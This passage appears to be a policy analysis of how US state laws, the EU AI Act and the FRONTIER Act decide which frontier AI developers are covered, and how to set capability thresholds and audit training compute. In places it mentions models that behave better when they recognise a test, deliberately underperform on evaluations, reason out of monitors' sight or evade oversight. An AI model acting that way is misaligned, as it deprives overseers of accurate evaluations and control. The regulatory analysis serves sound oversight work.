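Compute also tracked capability reasonably well at the time. Researchers had found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between the compute used in training and how well a model predicts text, and models that predicted text better tended to be more capable. A developer that cut its compute to escape the rules would usually end up with a weaker model. Caputo (2025) adds that regulators could use scaling laws to estimate how large an advance a training run would bring, and prepare for it.

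Heim and Koessler proposed compute as a first filter to trigger notification and testing, not as a measure of danger. They thought regulators should generally choose safeguards based on other evidence. Hooker warned in 2024 that compute thresholds could soon become obsolete. That autumn, Schuett, Choi and colleagues surveyed 166 experts for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025). The experts disagreed about what role compute should play, but widely agreed that it should not be used alone to decide whether a system's risks are unacceptable.

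### Frontier models below the threshold

The strongest evidence against the 10^26-operation threshold came from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, on December 4, 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) reported that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations, and that public estimates of their compute had typically been too high.

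The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) quotes Kaplan as writing that many of the models used "considerably less", and reports a later clarification that the figures include reinforcement learning. Commenter Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" does not rule out Anthropic's strongest models having used more.

The state laws have a gap because their main duties apply model by model. One model above 10^26 operations is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer in California, but its safety framework and release reports have to cover only models above that threshold. SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller models but does not require it. A company could therefore release a model below the threshold that advanced the frontier, and California would not require a report on it. Illinois auditors will also miss such models, because they check compliance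 with duties that use the same definition.

Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a 2025 paper by Ho and colleagues, estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, which means that developers can reach the same level of ability with a sixth of the compute. If that rate continues, the compute needed after *t* years to match a model that takes 10^26 operations today is:

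compute needed = 10^26 ÷ 6^*t*

A developer would need about 1.7 × 10^25 operations after one year and about 2.8 × 10^24, or one thirty-sixth of the original amount, after two. The requirement would fall below even the EU's threshold after about 15 months. If efficiency improved only threefold a year, the developer would need about 3.3 × 10^25 operations after one year and 1.1 × 10^25 after two. Companies keep many of their best methods secret, so a newcomer might take longer than either calculation suggests.

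Reinforcement learning has also changed what a given amount of compute can achieve. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining compute, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1%. By July 2025, industry observers thought that post-training took 10% to 20% of total compute, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan's Carnegie Endowment paper, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best scores on its capability index, which combines many benchmarks, began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. The acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reinforcement learning and of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, though the timing alone does not prove that they caused it.

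The state laws count the computing power used for reinforcement learning, but not the computing power a model uses to answer questions. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, performed better when it had longer to think. Its smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10^26 operations. A company can also run hundreds of small models on one task, which might make the group more dangerous than any single model.

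Distillation creates another gap. Suppose a company trains a teacher model with 3 × 10^26 operations, then uses 2 × 10^25 to train a student on the teacher's answers. The state laws do not expressly count the teacher's training towards the student's total. A recital in the EU act counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, which would include producing the teacher's answers but probably not the much larger amount used to train the teacher.

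Other counting questions lack clear answers. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask, for example, whether a developer should count a failed stretch of training that it had to repeat. Two states could set the same threshold and still disagree about whether a model exceeds it.

The 10^26 threshold could later cover too many models as well. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites forecasts of about 30 models above the line by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Those forecasts may be too high if they rely on the kind of outside estimate that Kaplan disputes, but they show why a regulator might want to raise the threshold. But to keep covering models as capable as today's, the regulator would have to lower it about sixfold a year, to roughly 4.6 × 10^23 after three years. Ordinary startups could afford that much compute, so a single threshold cannot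 cover every model above a fixed level of danger and still single out the leading companies.

### Covering the company instead

Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A company needs a great deal of it for experiments, even if each finished model is trained with less than 10^26 operations. The company's total spending may therefore be a better guide than the size of any one training run to whether it is working at the frontier.

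Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. Including planned spending lets the law cover a new company early. The FRONTIER Act counts only past spending, but its large tier starts at $1 billion over three years, an average of about $333 million a year.

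Company-based coverage could have included the unreleased OpenAI research model without anyone having to establish its training compute. It also suits dangers that arise outside the model itself, such as poor protection of a valuable algorithm or an employee who sabotages internal systems. A developer could report on its activities at regular intervals, with extra reports for major decisions. Regulators would then less often have to decide when a series of small updates has become a new model.

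Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect a spending threshold to need revising less often, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models do. They warn against basing coverage on dangerous capabilities, since a developer could avoid the rules by not looking for them.

A company might try to escape a spending test by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Banking regulators already deal with similar tricks by treating firms under common control as one, and the FRONTIER Act adds affiliates' spending together. There are so few frontier companies that an attempt would be hard to hide. Legislators should also count the value of any computing power that an investor supplies in exchange for shares. Otherwise, a developer could receive billions of dollars' worth without appearing to spend it.

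A small developer with a dangerous model is harder to cover. If a training run costs $100 million today, a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency would cut the cost of matching the result to less than $3 million in two years, even without cheaper chips. That is far below any spending threshold meant for frontier companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they have no very good answer for risky systems behind the frontier. They suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, because they think controls on who may possess a powerful model would threaten personal liberty and might not work. California's legislators also recognised this gap, and SB 53 states that smaller companies' models may eventually require further legislation.

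### Downloadable and foreign models

As written, the three state laws apply to almost any major developer in the world. Crowell & Moring conclude that a major developer is covered if people in the state can use its models. According to IRMI, an insurance publisher, New York's act covers models developed, deployed or operating even partly in the state.

The models covered could include one from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes its weights. But a New York official has no practical way to search an office in China, interview its staff or confirm its spending. Article 54 of the EU AI Act requires foreign providers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU. Some open-source models are exempt, but not those posing systemic risk. A representative gives officials someone to contact and hold responsible, but cannot guarantee them access to servers abroad.

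A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall the copies. Someone else can then cheaply remove the model's refusals, and that person may have no legal duties. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, the required compute to train the model, so a firm that downloads a large model and modifies it with a few thousand dollars of compute appears to fall outside the definition.

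Domestic cloud companies that offer the model to customers are easier to regulate. A law could require the largest of them to keep records, report serious incidents and add safeguards after an official warning. These rules would not cover people who run the model on their own machines.

The audit body can test a downloadable model without the developer's permission, so a capability test is a workable way to decide whether to cover such a model, though not a private one. Staff could measure how much the model helps with hacking or biology, including after someone has removed its safeguards. But they could not learn from the weights how well the company protects its next model or which models it uses internally.

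### Combining the tests

Spending should be the main test. The rules would cover any company that, together with its affiliates, has spent or plans to spend at least $1 billion in a year on general-purpose AI, whatever its revenue. A covered company's duties would extend to all its general-purpose models, including unreleased ones, regardless of training compute. Auditors could then choose which models to examine most closely. These rules would cover the laboratory with no sales and the Claude models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

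A compute test could provide early notice of other projects. A smaller developer planning to use more than 10^25 operations would send the body a short form with the expected compute, the model's purpose and a contact. Because the form would take little effort to complete, legislators could accept that many of the models it covered would be harmless. A full audit would follow only if the body found a reason for one.

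The body could fill some of the remaining gaps by designating a model or its developer when evaluations show that the model's abilities are close to those of models it already audits. This could include a distilled model from a small company. The body should publish its reasons, hear the developer's objections and allow an appeal, and the designation should expire after a year unless the body renews it. A small developer that secretly trains a dangerous model with fewer than 10^25 operations could still escape all three tests.

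Legislators should decide which tests apply and what duties follow, and let the audit body adjust the numerical thresholds. SB 53 gives California's Department of Technology sensible criteria for recommending definitions: they should be simple, developers should be able to apply them before training, and outsiders should be able to verify them. But the department can only recommend changes. If it proposed a new threshold in January 2027 and the legislature made it effective in January 2028, a year of progress in algorithms would already have made it out of date.

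The FRONTIER Act offers a faster procedure for raising thresholds, but not for lowering them. *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) says the power to raise thresholds is meant to keep coverage on developers whose activities present catastrophic risk. But if models trained with 5 × 10^25 operations turned out to be dangerous, the under secretary would have to ask Congress to lower the compute threshold. The bill requires a review at least every two years. Over two years, a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency would cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 36.

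Allowing thresholds only to increase protects small companies from an agency that wants to regulate more of them. Fixed upper and lower limits could also protect them while letting the body respond to new evidence. After a yearly review and public consultation, the body might move the spending threshold between $500 million and $2 billion, and the notice threshold between 10^24 and 10^26 operations. Changes beyond those limits would need legislation. Because raising a threshold can also favour one company, the body should publish an estimate of how many developers each change would add or release, and apply the same thresholds to all of them.

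## Setting capability thresholds that trigger duties

Regulators can use spending and compute to decide which developers the rules cover, but they should use capability thresholds to increase a developer's duties as its models become more dangerous. To write a threshold, a regulator has to name a harm, describe how it could happen, identify the capability that would enable it, choose a test, set the trigger value, add a safety margin, decide how often to retest and specify the duty that follows. AI that automates AI research is a useful example because developers already measure this capability, and OpenAI and Anthropic publicly disagree about how to limit it.

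### From a harm to an ability

Recursive self-improvement means that AI builds better AI, which then does the same. The harm is that a developer builds stronger models faster than anyone can understand or control them. Kaplan writes that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight.

The path to that harm starts with internal use. A company gives a new model to its research staff, and agents write training code, run experiments and analyse the results. The company uses those results to train a stronger model, which takes over more of the work. Staff have more output to review and check less of it. A month-long safety assessment still takes a month, but the model it covers goes out of date sooner. All of this can happen without a release, so testing only before release could come too late.

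Describing the path also helps to identify the ability that matters. Suppose AI does a share *s* of the research work in almost no time, while people do the rest at their usual pace. Research then speeds up by a factor of:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − *s*)

Automating half the work of research doubles its pace, automating 80% makes it five times faster, and automating 95% makes it 20 times faster. The last tasks to be automated therefore matter most, and they are probably the ones that need judgment, such as choosing which experiment to run. The ability to carry a research project from a question to a usable result without human help would be a better basis for a threshold than coding skill alone.

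Companies' safety frameworks already define capability thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of a model that helps people with basic technical backgrounds make and use weapons of mass destruction. The leading companies' 2025 frameworks defined dangerous levels of AI research by what a model could do and by how fast research was moving.

| Framework | Levels based on ability | Levels based on pace |
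|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "High": as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer. "Critical": a superhuman research agent | "Critical": a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Fully automates the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic | Dramatically accelerates the growth of effective training compute |
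| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Fully automates the work of any Google team that is improving AI, at similar cost | AI progress becomes substantially faster than its historical rate |

A company can test a model's ability before using it, but can confirm that research has sped up only after it happens. Thresholds based on ability are therefore better triggers than those based on the pace of research. However, none of these definitions includes a score that an outsider could check, so two auditors could easily disagree about whether a model was as useful as a mid-career engineer.

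OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets California's law and the EU code, covers risks including hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI applies its process to internal models only in some cases, for risks that come from a model getting around oversight. A model that greatly accelerated research without getting around oversight might fall outside that process, although OpenAI's main framework goes further than the law requires.

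### Domain tests and time horizon

A domain test, such as comparing how novices perform with and without a model's help, measures a dangerous ability directly. The result is easy to interpret because the task resembles the harm. But such tests are slow and expensive, and each covers only one danger. To measure a model's ability to do AI research, testers can give it real research tasks, but it is hard to find tasks that are difficult enough.

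METR's time horizon combines results from many tasks into one number. Testers record how long skilled people take on each task, then fit a curve to the model's results:

chance of success = σ(*α*(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, *h* is the time horizon, and *α* sets how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The chance of success is 50% when *t* equals *h*. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that human time strongly predicted whether a model would succeed.

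Hours of work are easier for a legislator to understand than points on an index, but the estimates are imprecise. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours in early 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model had passed so much of the test suite that few tasks remained to show its limits. If time horizons double every four months, the interval covers more than a year of progress. A 40-hour trigger would fall inside that range, so nobody could say with confidence whether the model had crossed it.

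The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single score. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. These errors matter more to a regulator, who has to decide about one model, than to forecasters, who care mostly about the trend.

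A tenfold increase in time horizon is harder to achieve from some starting points than from others. Fithian reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) and found that difficulty barely changed between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

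*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. When METR updated its measurements in November 2026, it added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Both kinds of task are hard to score. Paying experts to spend weeks on each of the longest tasks would cost too much, so METR often has to estimate how long a person would need. A program cannot grade open-ended work. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

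These results suggest that judgment still limits how much research AI can do unaided. A few experts scored the tasks using their own opinions instead of an automatic check, so the scores are less precise just as models approach the thresholds that trigger duties.

Developers have cited their models' failures on tests as evidence that the models were below dangerous levels. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this evidence is disappearing as models master one test suite after another. Passing nearly every task shows that a model's ability is high, but not how high.

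### A capability index

An index avoids dependence on any one test by combining many benchmarks. Epoch AI's version uses item response theory, a method that exam designers developed to compare people who sat different papers. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, gives the formula:

score of model *m* on benchmark *b* = σ(*α*<sub>*b*</sub>(*C*<sub>*m*</sub> − *D*<sub>*b*</sub>))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. When *α* is 1, a model two units above the benchmark's difficulty should score 88%, and a model one unit below it should score 27%. An analyst who sees those scores can infer that the models are three units apart.

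A computer does the same with every available score at once to find the best-fitting values of *C*, *D* and *α*. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on Anthropic's use of the method, explains that because all the benchmarks end up on one scale, the analyst can estimate a model's capability from whichever tests it has taken. Lewis counts about 50 benchmarks and 200 models in Epoch's data, with many scores missing.

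The units of Epoch's index are arbitrary. GPT-5's score went from 2.7 to 150 only because Epoch changed the scale. Anthropic runs its own version of the index with internal benchmarks, and its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's, according to *Over eight months of progress in two*, a post about the Mythos Preview model. A legal threshold of "150" would therefore be meaningless unless the rule also named the version of the index.

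A general score can also miss a specific danger, because a model might become much better at biology while its average hardly moves. For AI research, the score could either miss a danger or raise a false alarm. The recent acceleration in Epoch's measures comes mainly from programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check answers, and Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* warns that progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much. A model could therefore rise several points without getting any better at choosing research directions. An index is most useful as a screen for deciding when the audit body should run slower and more specific tests.

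### Pretraining loss and OpenAI's proposed limits

Pretraining loss is available earlier than any of these measures, because a developer can calculate it before post-training begins. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation. At each position in a text, the tester looks up the probability the model gave to the token (a word or piece of a word) that came next. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average negative natural logarithm of those probabilities. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 25% would have a loss of 1.39, and one that always gave it 50% would have a loss of 0.69.

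On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using models' loss to limit AI development. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on text from the company's own codebase, and conceded that this gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood. In a passage reproduced in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), he calls for "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Developers would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, which could be a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

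Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. This uncertainty is part of the argument for basing thresholds on loss, because a fall in loss might indicate abilities that nobody has thought to test for.

OpenAI may reach that range soon. Its GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761, and an unreleased model from November is at 0.732. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. At the faster rate, it would fall from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months.

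Kaplan replied on December 4 with Anthropic's own model losses and three objections. The figures below come from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), 机器之心's Chinese report on Kaplan's article. The index scores are from Anthropic's version of the index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
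| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Kaplan first objects that loss does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on the index. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 was also close to GPT-4 on OpenAI's chart, despite nearly three years of progress between them.

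The second objection is that a developer could easily make its pretraining loss look worse. It could change how training winds down, add a second training objective or leave the test text in an unfamiliar format, and then recover the performance through reinforcement learning. Customers do not buy a model for its pretraining loss. Kaplan thinks an index is harder to cheat, because a developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about its scores, and an auditor could catch the lie.

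Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and any of them could contain a scoring mistake. In automated audits of four recent Claude models, those with stronger pretraining misbehaved less. Haiku 5.5, the smallest, scored 3.19 for misbehaviour, and Fable 5.2, the largest, scored 2.67. Kaplan calls this result preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better because it recognised the test. Kaplan acknowledges that stronger pretraining is also dangerous, because it lets a model do more of its reasoning where monitors cannot read it.

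Losses are also hard to compare across companies. The Claude losses in the table are much lower than OpenAI's, but oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) explains that only the slopes are comparable, because each company measured its models on its own code. Davidmanheim adds that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this would not be hard. An audit body could do it by giving every developer the same secret text and asking for the loss per character.

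Even if the comparison were fair, loss would not measure skill. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves mathematically that the model with the lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one.

Pachocki and Kaplan disagree less than their exchange suggests. Pachocki wanted to combine loss with other measurements. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add an index score after post-training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up research and how involved people remain. The evidence favours that combination. A fall in loss is a good reason to schedule more tests, but o3 shows that they are still needed when loss is high.

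### The share of research that AI does

The most direct approach in this case is to measure how much AI actually contributes to research. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 18, 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

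These figures describe the tasks that staff chose to hand over, and researchers presumably kept back work they expected an agent to fail at, so the figures do not show that AI does 46% of OpenAI's research. They also count tasks, while the speed-up formula needs the share of total working time. A company could automate thousands of small tasks and still have to wait for a few people to decide what to do next.

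Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI systems, how well people oversee the company's AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. All three measurements depend on internal records, so outsiders cannot confirm them without access. Even outsiders with access may be unable to publish the evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. According to Newsroom America, METR found that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic.

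This measure also arrives late, because by the time a company sees its own research speed up, it is already using the model responsible. The share of research is best used to check whether earlier tests were accurate.

| Measure | Best use | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Domain test | Deciding whether a model has a specific dangerous ability | Other dangers, and differences between models that pass nearly everything |
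| Time horizon | Tracking progress on long tasks | Work that needs judgment; individual scores are imprecise |
| Capability index | Screening every new model | A sharp gain in one dangerous field |
| Pretraining loss | Warning before post-training | Gains from reinforcement learning |
| Share of research done by AI | Checking the other measures | Danger from a model that staff have not yet used |

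### Whether capability has a scale at all

Lewis argues that none of these measures has a true scale. A ten-degree rise in temperature is the same amount anywhere on the thermometer, but nobody has shown that a rise from 140 to 150 on an index is the same improvement as a rise from 170 to 180. The spacing between scores depends on the S-shaped curve in the formula, and other curves fit the data about as well. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes and its successor had one of 719, so taking the minutes literally would make that one update a bigger advance than all previous progress in AI.

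Lewis also doubts that the acceleration of 2024 was entirely real. Benchmark designers introduced many reasoning tests around the time reasoning models appeared. If the new tests separate models more sharply than the old ones, steady progress would look as if it had sped up. This error could affect both the index and the time horizon, so their agreement is weaker evidence of acceleration than it seems.

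The best reply is that a threshold only requires models to be ranked. Lewis accepts that a model with a higher score is probably more capable, and finds that models' index scores correlate at about 0.97 with their simple ranking. A driving examiner can decide whether a candidate is good enough without knowing whether one driver is twice as good as another. If testers have shown that a particular model can carry out research projects alone, a regulator could use it as a reference, so that any model that matches or beats it on the same tests crosses the threshold.

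A safety margin depends on the distance between scores, because the regulator has to assume that a three-point gap takes a predictable time to close. It can limit the error in that forecast by freezing the set of benchmarks and using only recent progress near the trigger. It should also rely on the forecast as little as possible, which is a strong argument for testing every new model.

### Setting the trigger and the margin

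The trigger value should depend on how the harm would happen. For automated research, oversight fails when new models arrive faster than people can assess them. Suppose a proper risk assessment takes 30 days. If research ran 3.7 times faster, the usual gap between major releases would shrink from about 110 days to 30, and assessors would only just keep up. By the speed-up formula, research reaches that speed when AI does about 73% of the work. Testers could sample real research tasks, weight them by the staff time they take, and set the trigger at a model that can complete 73% of that work alone.

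The calculation leaves out important factors. A shortage of chips could slow research however capable the agents are, and AI could make assessments faster. But the calculation gives critics something specific to dispute, such as whether 30 days is enough.

Running that test on every model would be expensive, so the regulator could use the index as a screen. Suppose that models tend to reach the trigger at about 150 on a frozen version of the index. The numbers that follow are hypothetical, and the best models already score well above 150 on existing versions. A developer's leading model scores 147, and the best scores have been rising by 13.6 points a year. The gap will close in:

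(150 − 147) ÷ 13.6 = 0.22 years, or about 80 days

If the developer tests every six months, its models could cross the trigger in the third month and work on research for another 100 days before anyone noticed. The index would rise by 6.8 points between tests, more than twice the gap.

Models also improve in jumps. *Over eight months of progress in two* estimates that Anthropic's score rose from about 153 to about 161 in the two months between Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, when the previous trend implied a rise of less than three points. A similar jump would take the hypothetical developer from 147 to 155 in a single release. No reasonable testing schedule would catch that in time, so the rule should require the developer to test each new model before staff use it for research. The developer should also retest every three months, because better tools and further training can improve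 a model that has already passed.

Measurement error further complicates the decision. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0, with a range of 151.5 to 158.4. Suppose the hypothetical index has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of two points. If nothing else is known about the model that scored 147, there is about a 7% chance that its true score is 150 or more.

The regulator can act at a lower score to catch more of the dangerous models, but it will also flag more of the harmless ones. The table compares a model whose true score is 151 with one whose true score is 146.

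| Regulator acts at a measured score of | Chance of missing the model at 151 | Chance of wrongly flagging the model at 146 |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 31% | 2% |
| 148 | 7% | 16% |
| 147 | 2% | 31% |
| 146 | 1% | 50% |

A threshold of 150 would miss the more dangerous model nearly a third of the time. If a miss does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, and the two models are equally common, 147 is the best of the four thresholds. Averaging four independent tests would halve the error, and a threshold of 148 would then miss the more dangerous model about 0.1% of the time and wrongly flag the other about 2% of the time. Averaging does not reduce errors that all the tests share, such as those caused by a model that deliberately underperforms whenever it recognises a test.

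A full margin needs 3.3 points for error, to miss no more than about 5% of models at the trigger, and 3.4 points for three months of growth. Early duties would therefore start at 143.3, which a model on the trend would reach about six months before the trigger. If the rule did not require a test before internal use, the margin would also have to allow for a jump like the one at Anthropic. That would add about 5.7 points and lower the line to 137.6, which a model on the trend would reach almost 11 months before the trigger. Testing each model before internal use therefore shortens the period of extra duties by about five months.

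The duty at the lower threshold should be light, because many of the models that reach it will be harmless. A developer whose model reaches 143.3 might have to run the full research test and give the audit body the results. The developer of the hypothetical model at 147 would already have to do this. If a model crossed the real trigger, the company's oversight would need an outside review before the model did more research.

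### Who sets the numbers and who has a reason to score low

Companies set most capability thresholds today. They know their models best and can revise a threshold quickly when a test turns out to be poor. But they also run the tests and must take on the duties that a crossed threshold triggers, so they have a reason to redefine a threshold as their models approach it.

A government agency has more authority and less to gain from a lenient threshold. But it may lack the expertise to set one, and it may keep its criteria secret, as the federal agencies that measure hacking ability do under the June 2026 executive order. A standards body can draw on experts from many organisations, but it usually works slowly. OpenAI says its governance framework draws on the ISO 42001 standard and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management framework. Both describe how an organisation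 should manage risk, but neither defines a dangerous level of ability.

The expert survey by Schuett and colleagues supports using capability evidence alongside compute, but does not settle who should set the thresholds. As with coverage thresholds, legislators could name the harms and the duties and leave the audit body to set and publish the numbers. A standards body would maintain the testing methods. Companies could adopt stricter thresholds.

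Developers want high scores when they advertise a model, but low ones when a high score would bring new duties. Kaplan probably overestimates how hard an index is to cheat, because a company can lower its score without selling a worse product. It can give the model fewer attempts, weaker tools or less time during the official test. Test settings differed in Kaplan's own comparison, where Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public ones.

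Auditors should therefore choose the settings, and the developer should have to report the highest score it has obtained for any purpose, including marketing. The audit body could also compare a model's loss with its index score. If the loss is unusually low but the score is mediocre, the model may have had little reinforcement learning, like GPT-4.5. In that case, more training could raise its abilities quickly, so an early retest would be sensible. The developer may also have tested the model badly on purpose.

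## Auditing the computing power a developer uses

A developer can get a low capability score by testing its model badly, but understating training compute is harder because an auditor can calculate it both from the model and from the chips that trained it. If the two results disagree, the developer would need to explain the difference.

### One training run, calculated twice

In pretraining, each token passes forward through the network, and the algorithm then works backwards to adjust the weights. The forward pass takes about two operations for each weight, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass takes about four. So:

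training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, nearly all of them weights. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and the formula counts only those. Suppose a company declares 500 billion active parameters and 34 trillion training tokens:

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.4 × 10^13) = 1.02 × 10^26

An auditor can count the parameters in the saved model and compare the number of tokens with the data records. The second calculation ignores the model and starts from the hardware:

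training operations ≈ chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful work. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. Suppose the company used 50,000 chips for 60 days at 40% utilisation, and each chip had a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second, which is the figure for Nvidia's H100 in 16-bit arithmetic:

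50,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.40 × (5.184 × 10^6) = 1.03 × 10^26

The results agree to within 1%, but that is reassuring only if the auditor found the utilisation figure independently. Companies usually calculate utilisation by dividing the number of operations from the first formula by the maximum their chips could have performed, so an auditor who used the company's figure would be checking the first calculation against itself. A better way to find utilisation is to rerun a short stretch of training on the same kind of chips and time it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also suggests a rougher estimate, based on the utilisation that others have achieved on similar work.

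Even good estimates cannot settle a case this close to the 10^26 threshold in the state laws. At 39% utilisation, the hardware-based estimate would be almost exactly 10^26, and at 38% it would be 9.7 × 10^25. An auditor should therefore report a range, and the law should specify which calculation counts when that range includes the threshold.

### Explaining a mismatch

Suppose the records show that the 50,000 chips ran for 90 days instead of 60. The hardware calculation then gives 1.54 × 10^26 operations, about 50% more than the model accounts for.

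A developer's chips may perform more operations than it declares for an innocent reason. To save memory, chips often discard intermediate results and calculate them again later. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a company that truthfully declares a run of 10^25 operations, although its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. Hardware failures might also have forced the company to repeat part of the run. But the extra operations could have gone into training on more tokens than the company declared, or into another model. The auditor would ask for the job logs and checkpoints from the period in question and rerun a sample of the work.

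A gap in the other direction suggests that some chips are missing from the records. If the company listed only 30,000 chips for 60 days, those chips would have needed 66% utilisation to train the model. Training commonly achieves around 50%, according to Baker and colleagues, so the auditor should ask whether the company rented more chips elsewhere. The gap might also arise because the company used 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles an H100's peak speed.

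Utilisation is the least reliable number in the hardware calculation. According to Baker and colleagues, it can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, hardware and software. A company could therefore explain away almost any surplus of chip time as inefficiency. But chips are expensive and companies try hard to keep them in use, so an auditor should want evidence for an unusually low figure.

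### What the model formula leaves out

The first formula covers one pass of training over a known amount of text. In reinforcement learning, the model also generates attempts before it trains on them, and generation takes about two operations per active parameter for each token. If the example model generated five trillion tokens of attempts and trained on them all, the generation would take 5 × 10^24 operations and the training 1.5 × 10^25. Together they would add about 20% to the total. A pretraining run of 9 × 10^25 operations is below the threshold by itself, but would exceed it with the same reinforcement learning added.

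The computing power actually used could be higher, because companies discard many attempts and have to run programs or other models to score them. Generating synthetic data adds more computation. A teacher model with 500 billion active parameters would use about 10^25 operations to write ten trillion tokens of training text. The formula also omits failed runs and the smaller experiments behind the final design, which can be a large part of a research budget.

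An auditor should therefore ask for a separate figure for each stage. A regulator can then add up the stages the law counts and compare two companies even if they define "training" differently.

### From one run to the whole company

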